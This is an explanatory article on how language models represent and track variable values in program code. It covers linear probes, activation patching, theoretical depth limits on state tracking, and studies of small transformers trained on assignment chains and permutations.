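# How language models track the values of variables in program code

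## Program state, assignment chains and ways to look for them inside a model

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict how a text continues. Its training text includes program code, and programmers now use language models to write code, explain it and look for faults in it. Unlike most other text, code can be run by a computer. During a run, the program's variables (names such as `b` or `total` that stand for values) take on new values line by line, and the effect of each line depends on the values at that moment. The code rarely states those values. Someone who reads the line `z = q` has to work out from the lines above what `q` is by then, and a model has the same task when it answers questions about the program or writes its next line. Researchers study whether a model's internal numbers contain the variables' values, at what points in the text they do, and whether the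 model's answers depend on them.

### Program states and assignment chains

The *program state* is the set of values that all variables hold at one point in a program's execution. The *trace* is the sequence of states that an execution passes through. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, take traces as their definition of what a program means: its meaning is the collection of all its traces, one for each input. A program without inputs, loops or branches has a single trace, with one new state per line. Here is one:

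```
b = 8
q = b
b = 3
z = q
```

What is `z`? Each line is an *assignment*, which gives the variable on the left the value of whatever stands on the right. The trace looks like this:

| After the line | b | q | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| `b = 8` | 8 | unset | unset |
| `q = b` | 8 | 8 | unset |
| `b = 3` | 3 | 8 | unset |
| `z = q` | 3 | 8 | 8 |

So `z` is 8, because it took its value from `q`, which took its value from `b` when `b` was still 8. An *assignment chain* is a series like this one, in which each variable takes its value from an earlier one until the chain reaches a constant. Each assignment in the chain is a *hop*, so this chain has three hops. Following it from `z` to the 8 is called *dereferencing*. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) use the same chain, without the line `b = 3`, as an example in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* and call the number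 of hops the referential depth.

In Python, `q = b` gives `q` the value that `b` has at that moment, so the extra assignment to `b` on line 3 doesn't change `q`. To trace `z` correctly, a reader must look at each step for the latest assignment to the relevant variable before the current line: from line 4 back to line 2, then from line 2 back to line 1. A reader who only follows names goes from `z` to `q` to `b`, takes the latest assignment to `b`, and wrongly answers 3. That answer would be right in a spreadsheet, where a cell that refers to another cell changes along with it.

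The example also shows that a program's state is more than a list of names and values. After line 3 there are two names and two numbers, and the state includes which number belongs to which name. *Binding* is the association of a name with a value, kept separate from other such associations. A conventional computer does this with addressable memory, in which the name leads to a location that holds the value. A neural network has no built-in equivalent and has to learn a substitute. In research on prose, "binding" often covers only associations that stay fixed. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in that sense and treats binding as a prerequisite for the harder task of tracking changes.

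### What a transformer does with the program

These language models are transformers, which first split text into *tokens*. Tokens can be words, pieces of words or single characters; in Wu and colleagues' setup, every character is a token, including line breaks. The model then assigns a vector, or list of numbers, to each token's position. The list has hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). The vectors pass through a stack of *layers*, 96 of them in GPT-3. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result back to them. The running total at each position is called the *residual stream*. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score for every possible next token, and these scores determine its answer.

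Each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, so whatever an earlier layer put there stays unless a later layer cancels it. Different directions within the vector can also carry different items, so one position could in principle encode both that `b` is 3 and that `q` is 8.

A layer contains two kinds of component. The feed-forward block transforms each position's vector on its own. The *attention heads* carry information from one position to another. For position i, a head gives every position j a weight aᵢⱼ according to how well the two vectors match by a learned measure, with the weights adding up to 1. It then adds to position i the sum

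Σ aᵢⱼ xⱼ W, over all positions j ≤ i,

where xⱼ is the vector at position j and W is a learned matrix that selects what to copy and in what form.

One plausible way for the number 8 to reach the `b` at the end of `q = b` takes two layers, because the 8 alone doesn't indicate which variable it belongs to. A head in an early layer copies the name `b` from the start of line 1 to the position of the 8. A head in a later layer, working at line 2, matches the `b` there with the copied name and brings the 8 across. The same mechanism can then copy the 8 from line 2 to line 4, one or more layers later.

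The condition j ≤ i is the part of the formula with the largest consequences for variable tracking. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe it, a head draws only on its own position and earlier ones. Whatever the model computes at line 2 is therefore the same whether line 3 says `b = 3` or `b = 900`, and the same whether the question at the end names `z`, `q` or `b`. Tang and colleagues point out what follows when the question comes last: the model cannot direct its tracking at the variable in question while it reads, since nothing yet singles that variable out. If it works out values along the way, it has to do so for every variable that might come up. (A question placed before the program would lift the restriction.)

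The rule also helps. At line 2, a head attending to earlier assignments of `b` can find only `b = 8`, because line 3 comes later. A model that resolves each line as it processes it therefore can't use the later value of `b` by mistake, as could happen in the example. A model that waits until the question can access both assignments to `b`, so it needs a way to distinguish which came before line 2.

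### Linear probes

To test whether the vector at the end of line 3 contains the value of `q`, researchers can generate thousands of programs of this shape with different numbers, run the model on each, and save the vector h from that position at some layer, together with the true value of `q`. They then fit a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that leaves the model unchanged. For each digit d, the probe computes a weighted sum of the entries of h plus a constant, w_d · h + c_d, and it picks the digit with the highest score. The probe is judged by its accuracy on programs not used to fit it.

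That accuracy has to be compared with a baseline. The example contains only two numbers, so a guess between them is right half the time (the *present-set baseline*, 1/K for K values in the prompt). The probe can also compute the answer itself. If the vector held only a copy of the program's text, a sufficiently powerful classifier could learn to run the program from that copy, and its success would be no evidence that the model had done so. Jin and Rinard designed an experiment around this possibility. *Probing Classifiers*, a review by Belinkov (2021), describes an older safeguard due to Hewitt and Liang, in which the same kind of probe is fitted to random labels, which it can get right only by memorising, and that accuracy is subtracted from the real one. Linear probes tend to do well in this comparison and more complex ones badly, which is the main reason for preferring linear probes.

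A probe's failure is also ambiguous. The value may be absent, encoded in a form that no linear probe can read, or located one token away from where the probe was applied.

Even when a probe clearly succeeds, that doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. Belinkov attributes this problem to the procedure, since the probe is trained after the model's training has ended and its score doesn't involve the model's own output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, mentions information left over from earlier processing that no later computation uses. Such leftovers can easily accumulate in the residual stream because what a layer adds stays there by default.

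*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a small example in which the correct answer can be decoded from a model's output scores but has no effect on the model's answer. The correct answer Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model gives the answer "0" a score of 0 and the answer "1" a score of Z − 2, which is either −2 or −1. Since "0" always has the higher score, the model always answers "0" and is wrong half the time, even though Z can be recovered without error from the score for "1".

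### Patching

To find out whether a model uses the information it encodes, researchers have to intervene in its computation. In an *interchange intervention*, or *patching*, they replace some of the activations (the model's internal numbers) in one run with those from a run on a different input, and observe the output. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) compares this to using a debugger. A programmer pauses two runs of a program at the same breakpoint, copies a variable's value from the first into the second, and lets the second continue. If its output changes to match the first run's, the variable controls the output. A language model has no named variable to copy, so researchers copy a vector, or part of one, at a chosen position and layer.

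*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a procedure that can be applied to the example. A researcher writes a second program that differs only in its first line, `b = 5`, so that the correct answer for `z` becomes 5, then runs the model on it and saves the activations. Next, the researcher runs the model on the original program, but overwrites the vector at one layer and one position, such as the end of line 4, with the corresponding saved vector, and checks whether the answer changes from 8 to 5. The researcher repeats this for the other positions and layers. Wu and colleagues also construct their second inputs by changing the constant at the root of the chain, and they count how often the new number becomes the model's top choice.

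An answer of 5 is informative because the original program contains no 5, so the number must have come from the patch. If the model instead gives a third number, the patch may only have disrupted something the model needed.

Patching can also mislead. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that it detects only what differs between the two inputs. Because both programs contain `z = q`, this pair cannot reveal where the model represents the link from `z` to `q`. They also distinguish activations that are sufficient to restore a behaviour from those that are necessary to maintain it, and neither property implies the other. If a model held the value of `z` at two positions and either was enough, overwriting one might change little, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the position was irrelevant. Such backups occur, though they usually compensate only in part; Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case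 in which they made up about 70 per cent of the lost effect. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) found that the choice of method and measure can also change the findings, using models of up to six billion parameters.

Probing and patching can give very different results. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) applied both to a 12-layer transformer that counts objects in images. In the last layers, probes on the objects' positions recovered the total count with over 90 per cent accuracy, but patching those positions did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly, yet copying the vector of a single object from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though that object was present in both. This was one small image model,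 and the patching pattern was checked on 20 image pairs, so the results don't show how often the same happens with code. They do show that a probe's accuracy, high or low, is a poor guide to whether a position influences the answer. Patching alone is also incomplete, because it shows that a position matters but not what information it carries.

### Four accounts of where the values are

With these tools one can state what would count as evidence for each of four accounts of variable tracking.

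In the *running state* account, one position holds the current values of all variables, and the model updates them as it reads. In a transformer, this means the end of each line must copy the state from the line before and change one entry. In the *per-line record* account, the position of each assignment holds only the resolved value of the variable set there. In the *lookup at the query* account, each line's positions hold only what that line literally says, and the model gathers and combines the pieces after it reads which variable the question is about. A *shortcut* is a rule that often gives the right value without following the program, such as picking the first constant.

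The table gives their predictions for the example. The last column shows at which of lines 2 to 4 the patch from the `b = 5` run, applied at some layer, should change the answer from 8 to 5.

| Account | Probe at the end of each line | Probe at the final token, after "what is z?" | Patch works at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running state | The whole state; after line 3, `b` is 3 and `q` is 8 | All three variables, whichever one the question names | Lines 2, 3 and 4 |
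| Per-line record | Only the value just set: 8, 8, 3, 8 | 8 for `z`; no full state | Lines 2 and 4 |
| Lookup at the query | 8 and 3 at lines 1 and 3; no resolved value at lines 2 and 4 | 8 for `z`, in later layers; no full state | None of them |
| Shortcut (first constant) | As for lookup | 8, even if the question names `b` | None of them |

In the third column, a probe for the value of `z` at the final token succeeds on every account, because the model is about to output that value. This result therefore can't distinguish the accounts, and a better test is whether probes can also read the *other* variables there. Tang and colleagues ran a test of this kind using a task about objects in boxes, with two sets of probes on the last token. Their global probes have to name the box that holds a given object, whatever the question, while their local probes only have to say whether the object is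 in the box that the question names. Success with the global probes would favour a running state, but success with only the local probes would fit lookup and a per-line record equally well. Distinguishing those two requires probing the earlier lines as well, which Tang and colleagues also did.

Line 3 is the best line for distinguishing a running state from a per-line record, because it does not mention `q`. If the value of `q` can still be read there, and overwriting that position changes the model's output for `z`, then the state of the whole program passes through the line. If the model keeps only per-line records, the record at line 3 is "`b` is 3" in both runs, so swapping one copy for the other changes nothing. The probe needs programs in which `q` does not always equal the first constant. Otherwise it might detect that an 8 occurred earlier rather than the value bound to `q`.

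Lookup and the first-constant shortcut show the same failures in the last column, so the `b = 5` patch cannot distinguish them. The original program's answer can't either, because its first constant is also the right answer. A second program that changes line 4 to `z = b`, making the right answer 3, can distinguish them. Patching line 4 from that run into the original should change the answer to 3 under lookup but leave it at 8 under the shortcut. Patching is often unnecessary, because asking for `b` in the original program already exposes the shortcut.

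More than one of these accounts can be true of the same model. It may use a shortcut on programs where that works and a more laborious method on others, as Wu and colleagues report of the small transformer they trained. Versions of lookup also differ in how much the model computes at each line before it needs the answer. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) studies a box task written in prose and describes a version in which information about a swap travels through intermediate positions and takes effect only at readout.

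### Reading a program and writing one

So far, the model has only had to read a finished program. When a model writes code, it uses the same network and takes each token it has written as input, but it is usually given the goal before it writes the first line. In Jin and Rinard's experiments, the prompt gives five examples of inputs with the outputs the program should produce. The model then writes the program token by token. After each token, the researchers run the unfinished program and compare its state with the model's activations at that point.

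The argument that nothing at a line can depend on the question does not apply when a model writes code, because the task comes before the code. The state is also immediately useful, since the correct next instruction depends on what the program has done so far. When a model reads code, however, the value of `q` at line 3 may never matter to anything that follows. Finding a running state while a model writes is therefore weak evidence that the same model would build one while reading, and failing to find one during reading does not settle whether the model builds one while writing. A model that writes code can also put intermediate values in the text, for instance in a comment after each line. Later positions can then retrieve those values from the text instead of reconstructing them.

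## What theory says a transformer can track without writing steps down

A language model that answers without first writing intermediate values has to resolve the whole program within its layers. Information moves between positions only through attention, so a transformer with L layers has L rounds in which the position of one line can use information from another. L is fixed by the model's design, but a program can have any number of lines. The length of program the model can track therefore depends on how much of the program it can resolve in each round.

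### Copy chains

Here is an assignment chain of eight hops:

```
a = 5
b = a
c = b
d = c
e = d
f = e
g = f
h = g
```

The simplest method copies a value one line further in each layer. In a program that begins with `a = 5` and continues with `b = a`, `c = b` and so on to `h = g`, the first layer copies the 5 to the line `b = a`, the second copies it to `c = b`, and the seventh copies it to `h = g`. A chain of 1,024 assignments would need 1,023 layers, more than ten times the 96 in GPT-3.

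*Pointer doubling*, a standard technique in parallel computing, is much faster. Each line's position starts with the right-hand side of that line, which is either the constant or a pointer to an earlier line. In each round, all positions simultaneously look up the line they point to and copy what that line holds at that moment.

| Line | At the start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
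|---|---|---|---|---|
| `a = 5` | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| `b = a` | a | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| `c = b` | b | a | 5 | 5 |
| `d = c` | c | b | 5 | 5 |
| `e = d` | d | c | a | 5 |
| `f = e` | e | d | b | 5 |
| `g = f` | f | e | c | 5 |
| `h = g` | g | f | d | 5 |

The pointers reach back one hop at the start, then two, four and eight, so k hops take about log₂ k rounds. The 1,024-hop chain takes ten. (The letters in the table stand for lines. If a program assigns `b` twice, the pointer has to lead to the right one of the two.)

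The method works only because every line does part of the computation. The last line gets the value 5 from `d` in round 3, which is possible because `d` had already resolved to 5 in round 2. If the earlier positions held only what is written on their lines, as in pure lookup at the query, the final position would have to follow the chain back one hop per round.

Doubling ends with a record of the value at each line, but the tests from the previous section could easily miss it. A probe for the value at the last line fails until round 3, because the position holds a pointer before then. The 5 travels from `a` to `b` to `d` to `h`, so if a researcher changes the constant and patches one line at a time, only those four lines can affect the answer for `h`. Patching `c`, `e`, `f` or `g` has no effect at any layer, even though the program itself passes the value through all of them.

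Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, proved that a transformer can solve a closely related task without writing steps down. The input is a string of letters, and one hop goes from a letter to its latest earlier occurrence and then to the letter just after that. In `baebcabebdea`, the final `a` last occurred in sixth place, where a `b` follows it. That `b` last occurred in fourth place, where a `c` follows, so two hops give `c`. A reader of code must also find the latest earlier occurrence when a program reassigns its variables. For k hops, ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers are enough (five layers for eight hops), with one attention head per layer and vectors whose length doesn't grow with k or with the string.

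They also showed that about log k layers are necessary if the model's width times its number of heads grows more slowly than k. The proof assumes an unproven but widely used conjecture about how many rounds of communication parallel computers need to distinguish one large ring of nodes from two rings half its size.

A proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training finds them, so Sanford and colleagues trained small transformers (0.5 to 5 million parameters) on strings of 100 letters with up to 16 hops. Models with four layers handled up to four hops, those with five handled up to eight, and those with six handled up to sixteen, as the formula predicts. Their attention patterns matched the intermediate pointers of the construction. The models saw every hop count from 0 to 16 during training, and the smaller counts may have helped them learn the larger ones. Training doesn't always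 lead to doubling, since the small transformer that Wu and colleagues trained on assignment chains follows them hop by hop through its layers.

### Programs that swap variables

In Python, the line `x, y = y, x` exchanges two values. Consider three variables and two swaps:

```
x, y, z = 1, 2, 3
x, y = y, x
y, z = z, y
```

The first swap changes the values of `x`, `y` and `z` from 1, 2, 3 to 2, 1, 3, and the second changes them to 2, 3, 1. Together, the swaps form a single rearrangement, or *permutation*: `x` gets the old value of `y`, `y` gets the old value of `z`, and `z` gets the old value of `x`. Combining permutations into one is called composition. The order matters, because the same two swaps in reverse order give 3, 1, 2. A model therefore can't find the final values by counting how often each swap occurs.

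However, the way the swaps are grouped doesn't affect the result. A model can compose lines 1 and 2, lines 3 and 4, and so on in the first round, then compose those results in pairs in the second, and reach the product of n swaps in about log₂ n rounds. This is the same doubling method as before, except that each position holds a rearrangement instead of a pointer.

A model can track three variables faster, in a number of rounds that doesn't grow with the program's length. Any rearrangement of three items is a rotation, possibly combined with one swap. The model can first work out at every line whether the number of swaps so far is odd or even, then add up the rotations modulo 3, counting each as +1 or −1 depending on that parity. Attention suits both steps because it can sum over the whole program in one round.

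This trick fails with five variables, because their rearrangements don't break down into counts of this kind. The exact statement uses two classes of problems. TC0 contains the problems that circuits can solve with a depth that stays fixed as the input grows and a number of gates that grows only polynomially, where gates can test whether at least k of their inputs are 1. NC1 contains the problems that circuits with two-input gates can solve with a depth that grows with the logarithm of the input length. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1. Most researchers believe that NC1 also contains problems outside TC0, but nobody has proved it.

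*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) combines two earlier results. Barrington proved in 1989 that composing permutations of five elements is NC1-complete, meaning that it is in NC1 and that any other NC1 problem can be converted into it very simply. Merrill and Sabharwal had shown that transformers solve only problems in TC0, assuming their numerical precision grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can correctly compose sequences of five-element permutations of every length.

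Merrill and colleagues give the example of a Python list with five entries, `[0, 0, 1, 0, 0]`, followed by lines that each swap two entries. Anyone who can always say where the 1 ends up can track permutations of five elements. A model limited to TC0 therefore can't evaluate Python in general, "at least in the worst case", as they write. They work out in full how to convert permutation problems into chess moves and only sketch the conversion to Python, but the Python version is straightforward enough that the missing detail matters little. The hard programs need only six variable names and plain copying, with no arithmetic, loops or branches, because `t = x`, `x = y`, `y = t` swaps two values.

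The difficulty of entity tracking also depends on how the problem is worded. Merrill and colleagues note that one well-known prose version isn't NC1-complete in its original format, while their own story of five people trading coins is.

### Long programs and short ones

The theorem is about one model that must handle every sequence of every length, so it rules out little for programs of the size people usually write or test. For any fixed maximum length, some transformer of modest depth makes no mistakes. Combining a thousand swaps in pairs, for example, takes ten rounds. In a ten-line program where the answer is three hops back, a model with dozens of layers has enough depth even if it follows only one hop per layer. If a large model gets such a program wrong, the cause must be something other than too few layers, most likely what it learned. Because the theorem is a worst-case result,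 a model could also be right on most long programs, for instance because few lines touch the variable in question.

A problem in TC0 can still be hard for a transformer to learn. Merrill and colleagues trained models on three composition tasks with 60 elements each and recorded the smallest number of layers that gave over 90 per cent accuracy. On the NC1-complete task, transformers needed more layers as the sequences grew, as the theory predicts. But they also needed more layers for longer sequences on a second task where order matters, which is in TC0. Either transformers can't express the constant-depth solution, or training doesn't find it. A recurrent network, which reads from left to right and updates a state of fixed size, solved all three tasks with a single layer at every tested length.

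That network keeps the kind of running state that the running-state account describes, and it is clearly the better design for swaps. For hops, the transformer is better. Sanford and colleagues proved that a recurrent network needs k layers for k hops unless its state grows with the length of the text, because it has to select what to keep before it reaches the letter that starts the search.

### What trained transformers do with permutations

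Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, examined which method transformers actually learn. They generated a million sequences of 100 permutations, for three elements and for five, and trained models to give the resulting arrangement after each permutation. Most of the analysis uses Pythia-160M, a 12-layer model pretrained on general text. They also trained other sizes of Pythia and GPT-2, with and without pretraining.

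Before looking inside the model, the researchers worked out what probes could decode at each layer under each of four possible algorithms. One probe decodes the arrangement reached at a position. Another decodes only its *parity*, meaning whether an odd or even number of swaps would produce it.

| Algorithm | Share of positions where the state probe succeeds | Parity probe |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential: one step per layer | Grows by equal amounts per layer | Grows likewise, or stays at chance |
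| Parallel: fixed number of layers (three elements only) | Complete after a few layers | Complete after a few layers |
| Associative: doubling | Doubles with each layer | Grows with the state probe, or stays at chance |
| Parity first, then associative | Doubles with each layer | Complete after a few layers |

The patching test used two sequences that differ only in their first permutation. At one layer, the activations at every position up to some point t were copied from the first sequence's run into the second's. Under the associative algorithm, information about the first permutation travels twice as far through the sequence with each layer, so the copied stretch must also double in length to restore the first sequence's answer. If the model computes parity separately in its early layers, patching later layers restores only part of that answer, because the output moves towards the right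 arrangement but keeps the wrong parity.

Every analysed model fell into one of two groups, associative or parity first, and the two tests always agreed on which. In both groups, the state probe's success grew roughly exponentially with depth. The parity probe succeeded from early layers on in parity-first models, but in associative models it failed at every layer or succeeded only at the last. At around the second layer of parity-first models trained on three elements, a probe gave the correct arrangement a probability of about 1/3, as expected when parity has ruled out three of the six. Li and colleagues also measured the share of sequence lengths at which an attention head attends significantly more to odd permutations than to even ones. The best heads in parity-first models reached 90 per cent with three elements and 84 per cent with five, while no head in the associative models reached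 6 per cent.

They found no sign of step-by-step simulation, which is implausible here because 12 layers applying one permutation each would cover only about a tenth of the sequence. If each layer instead doubled the number of permutations combined, seven layers would cover 100. Tang and colleagues likewise found no step-by-step updating in prose. The middle layers instead hold a summary of a stretch of the sequence, for example that the last four permutations together send the first item to third place. Such a summary is neither the current state nor the content of a single step, so a probe for variable values could fail there even when the model has already computed much of what it needs for the answer.

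The algorithm a model learned depended mainly on its architecture and starting weights, and sometimes also on the order of the training data. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the associative and parity-first algorithms. Pythia models usually learned the associative algorithm if they had already been trained on text, and the parity-first algorithm if they had not. Text-trained Pythia models learned the parity-first algorithm instead when they were first trained on parity alone. Associative models were generally more reliable on longer sequences, but accuracy in both groups dropped steeply soon after the training length, even though 12 rounds of doubling could in principle cover 4,096 permutations. The models had learned doubling only for sequences like those in training.

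It is uncertain how far these results carry over to code. Li and colleagues note that their signatures are necessary but not sufficient to show that a model uses the algorithms, and they leave open whether models use the same methods on other tasks. In a follow-up test they wrote the three-element task in English ("swap positions 2 and 3"), and the probes and patches again showed a doubling pattern. But all these experiments trained models to give the full state after every step or at the end of every sequence. Training on ordinary code doesn't require this, so it puts much less pressure on a model to work out the result of every line.

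### When the text does not fix the state

In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) made the permutation task more like real training data. They wrote it as a session at Python's interactive prompt, in which commands rearrange five variables and an occasional `print` reveals part of the state. The model only has to predict the next token. They fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a pretrained transformer, on sessions of 64 commands. With simple swaps, its accuracy fell quickly as the prints became rarer, from one after every command to one after every four. With arbitrary rearrangements, it didn't learn the task. A transformer of about 280 million parameters trained from scratch also failed.

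Depth is unlikely to explain the second failure, because that transformer had 18 layers and composing 64 commands in pairs takes six rounds. Li and colleagues had also trained smaller transformers to handle 100 permutations of five elements, using a correct label at every step and far more sequences. The training signal seems to have made the difference.

A *linear recurrent network* did learn the task from the same sessions and remained accurate on longer ones. Its state is a matrix H, which it updates at each token by H ← A·H + B, where A and B depend on the token. In DeltaNet, the variant used here, A = I − βkkᵀ, where k is a vector of length 1. If β = 2 and k = (1, −1)/√2, then A swaps two rows of H exactly. The standard version limits β to at most 1, so it can't make this swap, and it failed at the task. In the successful version, Siems and colleagues found one head that consistently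 set β to 2. Limiting β in that head made the predictions worse, while limiting it in any other head made no difference. Researchers have therefore located a running state and tested it by intervention, though in a network that isn't a transformer.

They argue that real code is harder to track than these sessions because its text often doesn't determine the state. A branch may depend on a random number, a file or an outside service. A model may skip a long-running loop and estimate its result. The task may also be to infer a program's input from its output when several inputs are possible. After `if random() < 0.5: a, b = b, a`, a reader can only give each order a probability of 1/2. If `print(a)` then shows the original value, the reader rules out the swapped order and rescales the remaining probability to 1.

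A linear network can't do the rescaling in its update because dividing by a sum isn't a linear operation. Siems and colleagues construct a sequence in which uncertain swaps alternate with partial reveals. One entry of the state starts at 1 and halves in each cycle, falling below a millionth after twenty cycles. They analysed two natural ways to represent the probabilities, but there may be others. This part of their work is mathematical and doesn't involve trained models.

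Unobserved state also affects how researchers test transformers. A probe's labels normally come from a single run of the program, so where the text leaves two values equally likely, a model that correctly represents both possibilities would still score only about half. If the program has no randomness or outside input, a reader who follows every step can work out each value, but a model that estimates the result of a loop can still be uncertain, and the same problem arises.

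## Small transformers trained to resolve chains of assignments

Wu and colleagues required much less of their transformer than Li and colleagues did of theirs. It receives sixteen assignments and a question about one variable, and has to output only that variable's value, a single digit. If it also computes the values of other variables, it does so only because they help with the final answer.

### The programs

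Here is a shortened program of the kind they used:

```
a = 2
c = a
b = 8
q = b
d = c
z = q
#z:
```

The last line is the query, and the answer is 8. A full program has 17 lines, 16 of them assignments. Variables are lowercase letters, values are single digits, and each right-hand side is either a digit or a variable from an earlier line. An assignment takes four tokens: the variable, the equals sign, the right-hand side and the line break. The queried chain has one to four hops.

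The lines for `a`, `c` and `d` form a distractor chain, which does not affect the answer. Some distractors, like this one, are independent of the queried chain, and others branch off from it, as a line `e = q` would. A branch resolves to the same constant as the queried chain, so only an independent chain can lead to a wrong digit.

How the programs are generated affects what the model learns. The right-hand side of each line is a digit with probability 0.3 and a variable with probability 0.7. When the generator picks a variable, it weights each available chain by the cube of its length, so a chain of three assignments is 27 times as likely to grow as a chain of one. It picks the query variable with the same weights, then selectively discards programs until all four hop counts are equally common. Wu and colleagues chose these rules after early trials in which models relied on surface patterns.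 With unweighted sampling, for example, a model could learn to associate the answer with the longest chain. Cubic weighting prevents this by producing several long chains in a program.

The weights also have the side effect that long chains tend to begin at the top of the program. The first line always contains a digit, because it has no earlier variable to refer to. Before the balancing step, the second line refers to the first in 70 per cent of programs, and the resulting chain is eight times as likely to grow as a newly started one.

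The model is a small transformer resembling GPT-2, with 37.8 million parameters, 12 layers, eight attention heads per layer and vectors of 512 numbers. It had no prior training on English or real code. Training made 15 passes over 450,000 programs, and the model had to predict every next token in the program as well as the answer. Most of a random program is unpredictable. Chain lengths help a little in predicting the right-hand sides, because the generator tends to produce long chains, but the digit that a variable stands for affects only the answer to the query, not the later lines.

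### Three phases of training

In the first 800 training steps (of 64 programs each), the model learned only that the answer is a digit. Its accuracy stayed at around 12 per cent, close to the 10 per cent expected from guessing a digit at random.

Accuracy then jumped to 56 per cent and stayed there until about step 14,000. During this time, the model relied on two shortcuts, picking the constant on line 1, or the one on line 2 if that line had one. It was right on over 90 per cent of programs whose answer was on line 1 and about 65 per cent of those whose answer was on line 2. It also did better on long chains than on short ones. A long chain usually starts on one of the first two lines, whereas the answer to a one-hop query can be on any line. Testing only the chains with the most hops would therefore have considerably overestimated the model's overall accuracy.

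After step 14,000, accuracy began to rise again. Wu and colleagues date the third phase from step 34,000 to the end of training at step 105,400, when the model answered over 99.9 per cent of 49,000 held-out programs correctly. Its accuracy no longer depended on the number of hops or on which line contained the answer.

Training runs from six random starting points went through the same three phases at slightly different speeds. In another run, the researchers removed 10 per cent of all pairings of a variable with a digit (such as `k = 7`) from the training programs, then tested the model on them. Accuracy was about the same as before, so the model had not simply memorised pairs.

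### The route from the constant to the answer

To find out how the trained model reaches its answers, Wu and colleagues replaced some of its activations with activations from runs where the queried chain started from a different constant, such as `b = 5` instead of `b = 8`. In some experiments they replaced the whole vector entering a layer at one token. In others they replaced only the output of a single attention head at that token, which shows what that head contributes.

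For the chain `b = 8`, `q = b`, `z = q`, the value 8 passes through five tokens. The table lists each head by its layer and then its number within that layer, so 6.5 is the fifth head in layer 6.

| Token | Where patching it matters most | Heads that bring the value there |
|---|---|---|
| `8` in `b = 8` | Up to about layer 6 | None, since the token is the value |
| `b` in `q = b` | Layers 7 and 8 | 6.5 and, to a lesser extent, 7.7 |
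| `q` in `z = q` | Layers 8 and 9 | 7.2, 8.3 and 9.4 |
| `z` in the query | Layer 10 | The same three heads |
| `:` in the query | After layer 11 | 11.2, 11.3 and 11.7 |

The table is a little more precise than the evidence supports, because its layers come from averages over many programs and Wu and colleagues attribute the second and third hops jointly to heads 7.2, 8.3 and 9.4. The order of the steps is clear, however. The value moves down the chain from one right-hand side to the next, reaches the variable named in the query, and then moves one token further to the colon, where the model produces its answer. It makes sense for the value to pass through the query variable first, because that token, unlike the colon, contains the name to look up.

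Head 8.3 takes part in both the second and the third hop. This requires the value to have a similar form at each line, whether the line contains a digit or gets its value from another variable. The researchers take this as evidence that the model reuses one representation along the chain, which requires fewer heads than a separate set for every hop count.

The route also formed in stages during training. In one-hop programs, patching began to work at the constant in layer 6, then at the query variable in layer 10, and success rates were high by step 60,000. The positions needed for the second hop became important later. Those needed for the third and fourth hops became important later still and never had as strong an effect.

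These findings all come from one of the six training runs. The other five had similar accuracy curves but may divide the computation differently among heads and layers.

### Names and numbers in the same vector

Head 6.5 can find the right constant for `q = b` only if an earlier layer has copied the name `b` to the token `8`.

Wu and colleagues looked for the copied name and the number in the vectors that enter layer 6. They took the vectors at the right-hand sides along the queried chain, excluding programs whose answer is on line 1, and reduced their 512 dimensions to the 256 directions along which the vectors vary most. They then trained two linear classifiers, one to predict the constant on the right-hand side and the other to predict the variable on the left. A penalty on the weights pushed each classifier to rely on few directions. The classifier for constants kept 10 directions, matching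 the number of digits, and the classifier for variables kept 26, matching the number of letters. In two-dimensional plots of these directions, the digits and letters form separate clusters by the end of training. The clusters are much less distinct in early checkpoints.

To check whether the model uses these directions, the researchers also patched the two sets separately. Swapping only the 10 number directions had the intended effect in 92.17 per cent of cases, and swapping only the 26 name directions in 87.08 per cent. The vector at the right-hand side of an assignment therefore works much like a cell of computer memory, with the name of the variable on the left as its address and the number as its content. An attention head can find the vector by the name and copy the number.

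These are high success rates for such small parts of the vector. The researchers don't report whether the two sets of directions overlap, or how often swapping the same number of random directions would succeed, so it is unclear how cleanly the model separates names from numbers.

### The shortcut that survives

Once the model can follow chains, it loses the line-2 shortcut but keeps the line-1 shortcut. By contrast, accounts of *grokking*, in which a network suddenly switches from a superficial solution to a general one late in training, often describe the new solution as replacing the old one.

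The clearest evidence comes from programs with two or more hops whose answer is on line 1. In these programs, the constant moves directly to the colon in the first layer, long before the heads in the table act. Patching the colon at layer 2 changes the answer in over 80 per cent of cases, and this rate stays high from the second phase to the end of training. In one-hop programs with the answer on line 1, the value seems to reach the colon both directly and through the heads in the table.

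Wu and colleagues tested the model on programs of 2 to 25 lines, although all its training programs had 16 assignments. Accuracy remained high if the answer was on line 2 or later, but if it was on line 1, accuracy fell sharply for programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17.

Token positions may explain this. With 16 assignments of four tokens each, the constant on line 1 is always 64 tokens before the colon, and this model's attention depends on the distance between tokens. A head can therefore find the first constant by attending about 64 tokens back. In a program with 20 assignments, the same distance leads to the right-hand side of line 5. The head probably doesn't depend on the exact distance, since accuracy holds up when the program length changes by a line or two. The researchers didn't test this positional explanation.

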